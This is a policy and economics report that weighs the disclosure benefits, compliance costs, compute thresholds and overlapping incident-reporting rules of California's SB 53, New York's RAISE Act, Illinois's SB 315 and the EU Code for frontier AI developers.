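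In the published version of the study, Hegde and colleagues (2023) estimate that disclosure came about 1.5 years sooner on average, compared with two years in the working paper, but they report the same pattern. In *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, a separate study of biomedical inventions, Hegde and Luo (2018) found that inventors became significantly more likely to license an invention before they received the patent, apparently because earlier publication helped them find customers.

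Patent applicants get a great deal of protection in return for publishing. Once they have the patent, they can claim royalties from anyone who used the invention after publication, as long as the claims haven't changed substantially. They can also keep an application secret until the patent is granted if they give up foreign patents. A company that publishes a safety framework gets no such rights over the ideas in it.

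### How far the evidence applies to AI

| | European accounts | US patent applications | US frontier AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What becomes public | Profits, risks and strategy | Enough technical detail for an expert to make the invention | Safety practices and summaries of risk assessments |
| Who had to disclose more | Mostly smaller private companies | Most patent applicants | Mostly companies with over $500 million in revenue |
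| Protection for the company | Exemptions for small companies | Royalties and a limited right to opt out | Redaction |
| Measured effect | Fewer innovating companies, but no fall in an industry's total spending | Faster spread of ideas; possibly more research | None yet |

Like the European companies, frontier developers must publish information without getting an exclusive right in exchange. But the European losses fell mainly on small companies in little-known niches, whose accounts alerted bigger competitors to a profitable market. Frontier developers' competitors already know that selling advanced AI models can bring in billions of dollars. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold publishes only basic facts about its model, most of which it would put on a product page anyway.

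The 5% figure describes industries with many companies. Applying it to frontier AI would be a mistake, because the American laws place most of their duties on a handful of companies.

The patent study doesn't apply well to SB 53 either, because a patent has to teach a reader how to make the invention, while a developer can comply with SB 53 without explaining how to build anything. Other companies can learn less from an SB 53 disclosure, so it should also benefit later research less. The study does suggest that disclosure can be useful in a secretive industry. Citations increased most in fields where many inventors had opted out of early publication, presumably because they valued secrecy most.

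Safety knowledge is also unusual because lawmakers want rivals to copy it. If one company publishes a sensible threshold for biological risk and four others adopt it, the first company may lose a small advantage, but the public gains. Large developers published frameworks voluntarily, which suggests they didn't expect to lose much by doing so. But they could choose what to leave out, and a law gives them less choice.

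### What rivals can and can't read

A rival can learn how a large developer looks for dangerous capabilities and responds to them by reading its framework, and how a particular model did in the tests by reading the transparency report. The model is already on sale when the report is published, so the rival can also run its own tests.

SB 53, in the text AGORA reproduces, does not require a report to include the model's weights, architecture, training data, training methods or the exact amount of computing used, which are the things a competitor would most want. A report might reveal that a model passed 10^26 operations, the threshold above which reports are required, but a developer can hide this by publishing the same kind of report for its smaller models.

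Plans for unreleased models are more sensitive. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and rivals would like to know how capable it is. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, writes that developers must publish summaries of the risks from internal use. That appears to be a mistake, because both laws have developers send those summaries to a state office in confidence.

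The three states use almost identical wording on redaction and confidentiality, but there are some differences in who can see what.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redacting a published document | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with another law | Same | Same |
| Outsiders with a right to see redacted passages | None named | None named | Independent auditor, from 2028 |
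| Internal-use summaries and incident reports | Exempt from public records law | Same | Same |
| Trade secret risks when officials share incident reports | Officials must "strongly consider" them | Officials "may consider" them | Officials must "strongly consider" them |
| First anonymized incident summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

A developer decides what to redact, and no official has to approve the redactions before publication. But it may remove only what is "necessary" to protect one of the listed interests, so a developer that blacked out most of its framework would risk a dispute with the attorney general. The redaction rules cover published documents and don't expressly let a developer remove trade secrets from its confidential filings, so protecting those secrets depends on officials keeping the filings safe.

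New York gives officials the most freedom to share. Its supervising office can pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and they stay exempt from public records requests afterward. The New York State Senate text has an apparent drafting error, since the exemption for internal-use summaries refers to section 1421 of the act but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably understand what the legislature meant, but a cautious lawyer might still keep the summaries vague.

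Illinois's auditors are another possible source of leaks because they can see unredacted material. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer can require auditors to read this material on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish the auditor's report and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the report, but can redact the report first. State officials who request the report also get a redacted copy.

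### Trade secrets and vulnerabilities

*California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a column from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says SB 53's transparency reports "could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities." In the next paragraph, the author says that ChatGPT wrote most of that passage and that it is accurate. The column doesn't mention that developers can redact both kinds of information.

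Developers can redact what they publish, which addresses most of this objection. If a developer has found a way to make its model resist manipulation, it can leave out the method and say that it removed a trade secret. If a test exposed a weakness that attackers could use, it can leave that out on the grounds that publishing it would endanger public safety.

Protecting trade secrets doesn't remove every risk of disclosure. Information can help a competitor without legally being a trade secret. For example, a company might learn from a rival's report that a certain outside evaluator is good at finding biological risks, and hire the same one. Attackers might also combine several harmless-looking details into something useful.

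The more a developer redacts to keep information from rivals, the less customers and researchers learn. An unlimited right to redact would remove almost all of a law's benefit along with its proprietary cost.

No developer appears to have shown that it lost a trade secret because of SB 53. The closest court case involves AB 2013, another California law that took effect the same day and requires companies to publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI. xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In a later motion, the company warned that enforcement would "gut the AI industry" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026).

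A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, as Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Its claim that the state was taking its trade secrets was too abstract at this stage, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments on November 18 but had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

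The ruling is preliminary and does not assess the size of xAI's losses. Still, AB 2013 covers information much closer to the core of the business than anything in SB 53. If xAI couldn't identify a convincing trade secret in that information, a developer would probably find it harder to identify one in a safety framework. xAI also signed only the safety chapter of the EU Code, which suggests that it worries less about disclosing its safety practices than about other duties, though that disclosure is mostly to officials.

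### What the information is worth

Published information has value only if somebody makes a better decision because of it. A rough estimate for one reader is:

value of a report = chance that it changes a decision × gain from the better decision

Suppose 200 large customers are each choosing between two AI models, and picking the safer one would reduce each customer's expected losses by an average of $100,000. If the reports lead one customer in 20 to switch to the safer model, they are worth $1 million in total, which is more than the highest estimate of annual paperwork costs, $562,000 at $200 an hour. If they lead only one in 200 to switch, they are worth $100,000, and the paperwork could cost more than customers gain from it.

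Nobody appears to have measured the real figure. It may be low for ordinary customers, because SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks. A bank choosing a model to answer customers' questions wants to know how often the model makes mistakes, and it would learn little about that from a summary of the model's ability to help build weapons.

Insurers could use information about a developer's safeguards to set prices, and a record of past incidents would be even more useful. But they will see only anonymized totals of the few incidents that meet the narrow legal definition. An insurer can also demand information privately before covering a developer, so the public reports may add little.

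Researchers and watchdogs, including Stelling's team, Zhu and the Midas Project, have already used the documents. This is good evidence that people read frameworks closely, but it doesn't measure the value of what they learn. Stelling's team worked with documents that companies had published before SB 53 took effect, so that study can't be attributed to the law.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can improve accountability, competition and public trust. California made a similar argument in defense of AB 2013, telling the appeals court that the law serves an important government interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's brief defending the law, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. These are reasonable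 accounts of how disclosure could help, but none includes an estimate of how much it does.

The largest benefit of disclosure may be better laws. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors write that governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Information from developers could reduce both dangers. It could also spare companies a stricter law if it showed that a feared risk was small. Avoiding one unnecessary two-week testing requirement would be worth far more to a company of Anthropic's size than it spends on reports. Some of the group have since joined organizations with a stake in the law, including California's Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic.

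By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must review recent developments and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review is the first official chance to use the evidence, but the law does not require the department to estimate the value of the published information.

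## Fixed costs and company size

A frontier AI framework covers the same ten subjects whether its developer employs 200 people or 20,000. Much of the work of writing one is therefore a fixed cost, which weighs more on a smaller company:

burden = fixed cost ÷ annual revenue

The highest estimate of yearly staff costs, $562,000, assumes 2,810 hours at $200 an hour. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The table compares Anthropic with smaller companies.

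| Annual revenue | $562,000 as a share of revenue | Do the American laws require most of this work? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 11% | No |
| $50 million | 1.1% | No |
| Just over $500 million | 0.11% | Yes, if the company has trained a frontier model |
| $5 billion | 0.011% | Same |
| $68 billion | 0.0008% | Same |

A company just over the threshold spends about 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, which is 136 times Anthropic's share. A company with $5 million in revenue doesn't have to write a framework, so it avoids a burden of 11% of revenue, which would be a serious problem. If it had trained a frontier model, its basic transparency report and any incident reports might take 40 hours a year and cost $8,000, or 0.16% of revenue.

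Revenue is a poor measure of whether a young AI company can afford to comply, because the company may have raised billions of dollars before selling anything. Training cost is a better measure. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so 10^26 operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $140 million. An $8,000 report would add about 0.006% to that cost, so a start-up that can afford the training can afford the report.

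### Compliance costs across the US economy

If fixed costs were all that mattered, the smallest companies would carry the heaviest burden. American data show a different pattern.

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of a company's wage bill pays for compliance with government rules, using data on the jobs at individual workplaces and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. From 2002 to 2014, the average share was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on the measure, and the total reached $239 billion in 2014.

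In the published version of their study, Trebbi and Zhang report that companies with around 500 employees spent the highest share of wages on compliance. Their share was about 47% higher than that of the smallest companies and 18% higher than that of the largest. If the smallest companies spent 1% of wages on compliance, companies with around 500 employees would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

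Fixed costs can explain why the share spent on compliance falls as a medium-sized company grows large. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists two other factors the economists considered, tiered rules and uneven enforcement. Both could explain why the smallest companies spend the least, since lawmakers often exempt them and inspectors may leave them alone.

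California's SB 53 combines a fixed cost with an exemption, so it should produce a similar pattern. The burden would be heaviest for a developer that has just passed $500 million in revenue, not for a start-up.

The study counts employees' wages but not payments to outside lawyers and accountants. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the economists cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. A start-up with no staff lawyer probably relies on outsiders more than that, so the study may understate such a company's compliance costs. The study also does not measure innovation.

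Comparing compliance costs with revenue may understate the burden on an AI company that earns a lot with few employees. At a developer with 1,000 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, 2,810 hours of compliance work is 0.14% of all working time. At one with 100 employees, it is 1.4%. Federal paperwork of every kind takes the equivalent of 3.2% of working hours in an average year, according to the Kenan Institute's *Up to Code*. A developer just above the threshold with very few employees would notice the extra work, even if the cost were small relative to its revenue.

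### How a threshold can hold companies back

Exempting small companies spares them paperwork but gives them a reason to stay small. Economists have studied this problem closely in France, where many labor rules begin to apply when a company reaches 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and share profits with staff.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen compared French companies' size with their patents. Larger companies were generally more likely to innovate, but the share that did so fell sharply just below 50 employees, the threshold for additional labor rules. Companies just under the threshold also increased their innovation less when demand for their products grew. A company with 48 employees that invents a successful product will probably have to hire people to make it, and the additional rules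 then reduce its gain from the invention.

Using a model, the economists estimated that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by about 5.4%. The loss was in small improvements rather than major inventions, presumably because a major invention is valuable enough to justify growing past 50 employees and complying with the rules. The drop in innovation among companies just below 50 employees is visible in the data, whereas the 5.4% estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

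The same reasoning applies to SB 53's revenue threshold, but the effect is less worrying. At a profit margin of 15%, a company needs about $3.7 million in sales to cover a cost of $562,000, so crossing the threshold would leave it worse off only if its annual revenue was between $500 million and about $503.7 million. Another $500,000 in combined fees from New York and Illinois would raise the upper figure to about $507 million. A company growing by 47% a quarter, as Anthropic recently did, would pass through that range in less than four days.

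The paperwork would cost about 0.75% of such a company's profit, less than a third of the French estimate, and 0.075% once the company had grown tenfold. Growth doesn't reduce a French employer's relative burden as easily, because many labor costs rise with every new employee. A developer that is losing money to grow quickly has even less reason to turn away customers to avoid a report.

Companies can avoid the computing threshold more easily than the revenue threshold, because they choose how long to train a model. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has never trained a frontier model. If it stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, it has no obligations under SB 53. If it goes slightly over 10^26, it needs a framework, internal-use summaries and everything else the law requires. Staying under the threshold saves the equivalent of about 0.4% of a $140 million training bill. A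 company already near the threshold might stop short for that, but it is a weak reason to give up a much better model.

A developer that already has one frontier model saves less by keeping the next one small, because it avoids only that model's transparency report. A more serious worry is that developers can get around the threshold without giving up much capability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that regulators account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer builds on an existing model, for instance by training a new model on the existing one's output.

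### Which companies the laws cover

California does not appear to have published a list of the companies SB 53 covers, and outsiders can't easily compile one because developers usually keep their training computation secret. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Carnegie expected other major developers to pass that threshold soon.

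The companies most likely to qualify as large frontier developers in 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists seven other companies that had published safety policies by December 2025: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. A company can publish a policy voluntarily even if the law doesn't apply to it. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA earn far more than $500 million a year, so their status under the law depends on whether they have trained a model above the computing threshold.

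The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* explains that the bill's revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million in response to opposition. Few companies can spend about $140 million on training one frontier model while earning less than $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with no product could, but it would still owe basic transparency reports and incident reports. If a company with billions in revenue bought control of the laboratory, the buyer's revenue would count too, and the laboratory would owe the full set of duties.

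SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. An open-weight developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish the same transparency report as a company that keeps its weights private. Open-weight developers have more trouble detecting incidents because other people run the models on their own computers. But the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so the deadline does not require it to monitor every copy.

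A start-up that downloads an open model and adjusts it for its own customers is not a frontier developer unless the start-up itself uses more than 10^26 operations. Most start-ups that build on open models are therefore not frontier developers.

Some well-known open-weight models have fallen outside the law. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models were below the law's threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jailbreaking a model means getting it to ignore its safety rules.

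### What Anthropic's disclosure means for the 10^26 threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the law also does not cover many of the company's models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of what AI could do.

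*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification by another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, that the figures include the later stages of training. Because SB 53 counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, this means the models are not "frontier models" under California's law, or under the New York and Illinois laws that use the same threshold.

Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and "most" implies that some models exceeded it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the same page, guesses that these include the company's Mythos and Fable models.

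The threshold affects the cost of transparency reports more than the cost of the framework. Suppose a company releases eight models in a year and only two exceed the threshold. It needs one framework either way, but only two transparency reports instead of eight. If the company would have published system cards for the other six anyway, the law adds no cost for those models, but it also doesn't guarantee the public any information about them.

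A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2028. A company could then earn billions of dollars from extremely capable models without having to report on them, while a less efficient rival would have to report on a model that was no more dangerous.

McCandlish similarly argued that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how far AI is speeding up research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure. Anthropic had called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes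 it trains models more efficiently than they do. Because the proposal covers only large developers, it would extend the law to more models but not to start-ups.

In 2025 the more common prediction was that the law would gradually cover too many companies. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" as computing improved and investment continued. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put numbers on the trend:

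| Threshold | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| More than 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |

The study projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated the share that would go into training, and divided that share between large and small models according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

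If the number of models grew from two to 81 at a steady percentage rate, there would be about 11 by the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have published an actual count. Anthropic's disclosure gives reason to suspect that the true number is lower than outsiders would estimate, since McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the computing behind Claude. But one company's models aren't enough to show that the whole forecast was wrong, and two years remain before its end date.

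Even if the forecast of 81 models is accurate, fewer than 81 companies could be writing frameworks. If ten developers trained all the models, each would write one framework and about eight transparency reports over several years. Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals include models released only in countries such as China, which American or European rules might not cover.

A threshold could move with the technology, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. One study's median forecast was that such a threshold would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number of covered models fairly stable, but a developer might not be able to tell whether its model was covered if a rival kept the size of its largest training run secret.

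California's Department of Technology will have to weigh such problems in its annual review of the law's definitions, required by the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The criteria reproduced in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* include whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A computing threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but it is hard for outsiders to check while companies keep their figures secret. Outsiders can test a finished model against a capability threshold, but its developer can't be sure beforehand how capable the model will be. This uncertainty would be especially troublesome for a small company deciding whether it can afford a project.

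### Start-ups and the $344,000 figure

Critics who say that AI rules crush start-ups often cite PerceptIn, a small company that made self-driving vehicles and spent $344,000 per project on compliance. The figure comes from *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) by Weiyue Wu and PerceptIn's founder, Shaoshan Liu.

The money was spent on meeting the rules for putting self-driving vehicles into service. A self-driving company has to satisfy authorities that its vehicle can operate safely in a particular place, and may have to do so again elsewhere. The figure doesn't include any costs of complying with frontier AI reporting laws, and Wu and Liu published it more than two years before SB 53 passed.

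PerceptIn's compliance costs grew with each project. At $344,000 per project, ten projects would cost about $3.4 million. Under SB 53, a single framework covers all of a developer's frontier models. PerceptIn also had to comply despite being a small company, while SB 53 exempts companies of its size from most duties even if they train frontier models.

The example is still a fair warning that approval rules can be very expensive for a start-up that has to prove its product's safety to several authorities, particularly when each wants different evidence. But it is one company's account of its own costs in one industry, so it can't support a claim about AI start-ups in general.

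OpenAI's 2025 warning about early-stage teams doesn't apply to the final version of SB 53 either, because most such teams train models with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Some opponents of heavier regulation accept this. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued for the law's limited scope in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, while noting that the law's value would depend partly on whether California kept the definition of "frontier" up to date.

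Start-ups have more reason to worry about future rules than current ones. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." In November 2026, state officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

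These are recommendations, and a bill based on them could still exempt small companies. The Future Society put the cost of one outside evaluation of a very large model at about €216,000. A start-up's model might cost less to test, but without an exemption, one evaluation at that price would take almost 11% of the revenue of a company earning €2 million a year. The Center for Data Innovation warns in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that drawing the line too broadly means that "relatively benign models face unnecessary regulation."

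### Costs passed on to smaller companies

A start-up that the laws don't cover might still pay for them through its suppliers. Many start-ups build their products on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which could raise prices to recover the cost of compliance.

If Anthropic passed on $562,000 in compliance costs evenly across $68 billion in revenue, a start-up that spent $1 million a year on Claude would pay about $8 more. Even if the true cost were 100 times higher, the start-up would pay about $830 more. Nobody appears to have measured any effect on prices, and one this small would be impossible to separate from ordinary price changes.

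New contract terms could cost a start-up more than the price increase. A frontier developer that must report incidents has a reason to ask business customers to tell it quickly when a model behaves dangerously, and perhaps to keep records that would help it investigate. It may also tighten its usage restrictions, because it must describe them in the transparency report. If a start-up's lawyer spends five hours on the new terms at $400 an hour, the bill is $2,000, about 240 times the price increase.

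Companies may also spend time finding out whether the law affects them. An article in the National Law Review advised healthcare organizations to determine whether they or their AI vendors qualify as frontier developers, though it noted that most vendors would not. A hospital buying a scheduling tool should be able to check with one email. But thousands of organizations could each send one, and cost estimates for a law that applies to a handful of developers leave out the time they spend.

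## Overlapping laws: the cost of obeying several regimes at once

A large frontier developer that sells its models everywhere already has to obey California's law and the EU's AI Act. New York and Illinois will join them in January 2027. The cost of each additional law depends on how far it differs from the ones the company already follows:

cost of another law = cost of finding the differences + cost of the work that only the new law requires

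Suppose a company spends 100 hours investigating an incident and five hours writing and filing the report, so complying with one state's law takes 105 hours. If two more states require the same facts in the same form, the total rises to 115 hours at most. If each state defined an incident so differently that the company had to start a new investigation for each one, the total would be 315 hours. Complying with three laws can therefore take about 10% more time than complying with one, or three times as much.

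### A theft of model weights under four regimes

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large frontier developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of one of its frontier models. As far as anyone knows, the theft has hurt nobody.

The developer doesn't have to report the theft to any of the three states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury," and the New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly texts repeat that condition word for word. The EU Code has no such condition, and CSIS gives the deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach as five days, so the developer should report the theft to the EU's AI Office by March 6.

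Three weeks later, the thieves use the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured. At noon on March 22, the police show the developer evidence that its model was probably involved. The developer confirms this on April 1.

The theft is now a critical safety incident in all three states. New York and Illinois require a report by noon on March 25, because their 72 hours start when the company learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, so the report could be due on April 6 if the company discovered the theft when it saw the evidence, or April 16 if it discovered the theft when it confirmed it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes California's rule as applying only once an incident has definitely happened, which would favor the later date.

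| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft that hurts nobody | No report | No report | No report | Report |
| Theft that leads to an injury | Report | Report | Report | Report |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days for the breach; 15 for harm to health; 10 for a death |
| Deadline runs from | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having a reasonable belief that it did | Having a reasonable belief that it happened | Becoming aware of it |
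| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same | Same | A fuller account, with a root cause analysis in the final report |

All three states also have a 24-hour rule. If the thieves were still attacking hospitals and lives were at risk, the developer would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by noon on March 23. In Europe, the developer would have two days to report an attack that seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

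The state laws' incident-reporting rules overlap almost completely. One page would satisfy all of them, and the developer could send it to four offices on the same afternoon. All three laws let a company amend its report later, so it doesn't have to finish its investigation in 72 hours. The second and third laws add the cost of a few hours of a lawyer's time, plus the cost of working faster. A company that learns of an incident at 6 p.m. on a Friday has to report it by 6 p.m. on Monday, so it needs lawyers and engineers on call over the weekend, though California's 24-hour rule already gives it a reason to have them.

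The EU's rules add much more work because they cover different events and require a longer report. Under the Code, the company must also update its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

Some of this work would happen without any frontier law. Almost all companies would investigate the theft of their most valuable asset, and federal securities rules already require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

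### How the deadlines came to differ

According to Route Fifty, Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, but New York legislators made 72 hours and the reasonable-belief test conditions for accepting her other changes. Illinois then copied New York instead of setting a third deadline, though people who want uniform rules can still see the split with California as the beginning of a patchwork.

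Even specialists get such differences wrong. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's client alert, omits the injury condition from its summary of the rule on stolen weights. A company relying on it might report a theft that the law doesn't cover. CSIS gives Illinois's usual deadline as 15 days rather than three, so a company relying on that figure could file 12 days late.

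Even SB 53 alone contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one in the whistleblower chapter also covers thefts of model weights that lead only to property damage or loss. A company has to pay a lawyer to identify this difference, but only once.

The states could have removed most of the duplicate filing by accepting one another's reports. Instead, each provides only for accepting a federal standard, and on different terms:

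- California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies California's incident reporting section.
- New York has almost the same provision, but the developer must still send the state a copy of each federal report.
- Illinois is more generous in one way, because following a designated federal standard satisfies the whole act. It is also harder to please, since the federal standard must require independent audits.

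A federal reporting rule could therefore replace much of the state paperwork on incidents without displacing any state law.

### Frameworks and transparency reports

The overlap is greater for the documents that take longest to write. All three states list the same ten subjects for a framework and the same contents for a transparency report. New York, unlike California, requires the framework to describe its subjects "in detail," so *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, slightly overstates the similarity when it concludes that the two states "mandate identical frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports." A framework detailed enough for New York would still satisfy California.

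Illinois requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format but doesn't define the term. A developer that publishes its system card only as a PDF might have to add a version that software can read more easily, which would take hours. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, and that is the expensive difference from the other laws.

Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI designed a single document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to match all three states' requirements, and released it on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. The law firm advises other developers to build "a single integrated program" as well.

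A company can reuse only part of its American compliance work in Europe. The American laws and the EU Code all cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the company can describe its tests for those risks once. The Code also covers large-scale manipulation, which the American laws leave out, so a developer that had never tested for it would have to design tests, run them and write up the results. It would also need a fuller version of its documentation for the AI Office.

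Suppose a European Model Report takes 400 hours to write, and the company can reuse American work that covers 250 of them. The European report then adds 150 hours, or $30,000 at $200 an hour. If it also requires new tests that take two researchers three months, the tests cost several times as much as the added writing.

### What duplicated oversight has cost other companies

The best evidence that overlapping rules harm companies comes from research on federal regulation. In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), the economists Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova sorted the text of the Federal Register, where federal agencies publish their rules, into topics and measured how widely each topic was spread across agencies. They used companies' annual reports to judge which topics mattered to each company.

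Companies that faced more fragmented oversight had higher costs and lower productivity, profitability and growth. Fragmentation also discouraged new companies from entering an industry and made small ones more likely to leave. Agencies caused some of the harm by repeating one another's demands, but more of it by making inconsistent ones.

This finding supports the critics' general point that several reasonable rules can hurt a company when they don't fit together. The finding is harder to apply to frontier developers. The economists studied federal agencies across the whole economy, while the frontier laws come from three states and have nearly the same text, and inconsistency was a larger problem in the study than repetition. Companies under many agencies may also differ from other companies in ways that are hard to measure. Nobody can use the study to estimate how much New York's law adds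 to the cost of complying with California's.

The American laws and the EU Code differ on which incidents count, which risks matter and who should read the full documents. These differences look more like the inconsistency that Kalmenovitz and colleagues found to be costly.

### The patchwork argument

Critics point out that a developer sells the same model nationwide. Training a separate model for each state would be impractical, so the company has to satisfy every state's law at once. Andreessen Horowitz's complaint about small developers with no ties to the states concerned is one version of this argument. President Trump objected more broadly in November 2025, demanding one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

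People who make this argument often count every state AI bill. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, reports that states introduced more than 1,200 in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. Only two of the enacted laws (a little over 1%) were frontier reporting laws, SB 53 and the first version of RAISE. The other laws may well burden the companies they cover, and some frontier developers have to obey many of them, but counting them doesn't show how much more it costs to publish a safety framework in three states instead of one.

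The evidence on the frontier laws points toward a common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard," and Crowell & Moring agrees. Latham & Watkins's low estimate of new spending under the Illinois law fits this view. OpenAI, which warned about compliance burdens in 2025, endorsed SB 315 and said the three states were beginning to create a national framework. Dunne compares this with Europe's data protection law, which many global companies chose to follow everywhere because running separate systems would have been more trouble.

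California and Illinois have also prevented some fragmentation at the local level. California blocks cities and counties from adding their own rules on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. New York's law does not address local rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

Even so, three attorneys general may interpret the same words differently. One might decide that a change to a framework was "material" when another thinks it was trivial. A single failure can also break three laws. From 2028, when Illinois's framework duty begins, a developer that ignores its own framework once could owe up to $3 million in total for a first violation. The maximum would rise to $7 million for a later one, because New York and Illinois triple their fines for later violations.

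More states could pass their own laws. CSIS describes bills in Massachusetts and Michigan. The Massachusetts bill closely resembles SB 53, so it would add another recipient for documents that already exist. The Michigan bill covers companies that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million on all their models in the past 12 months. It also requires outside audits, so it would bring in different companies and make some of them do new work.

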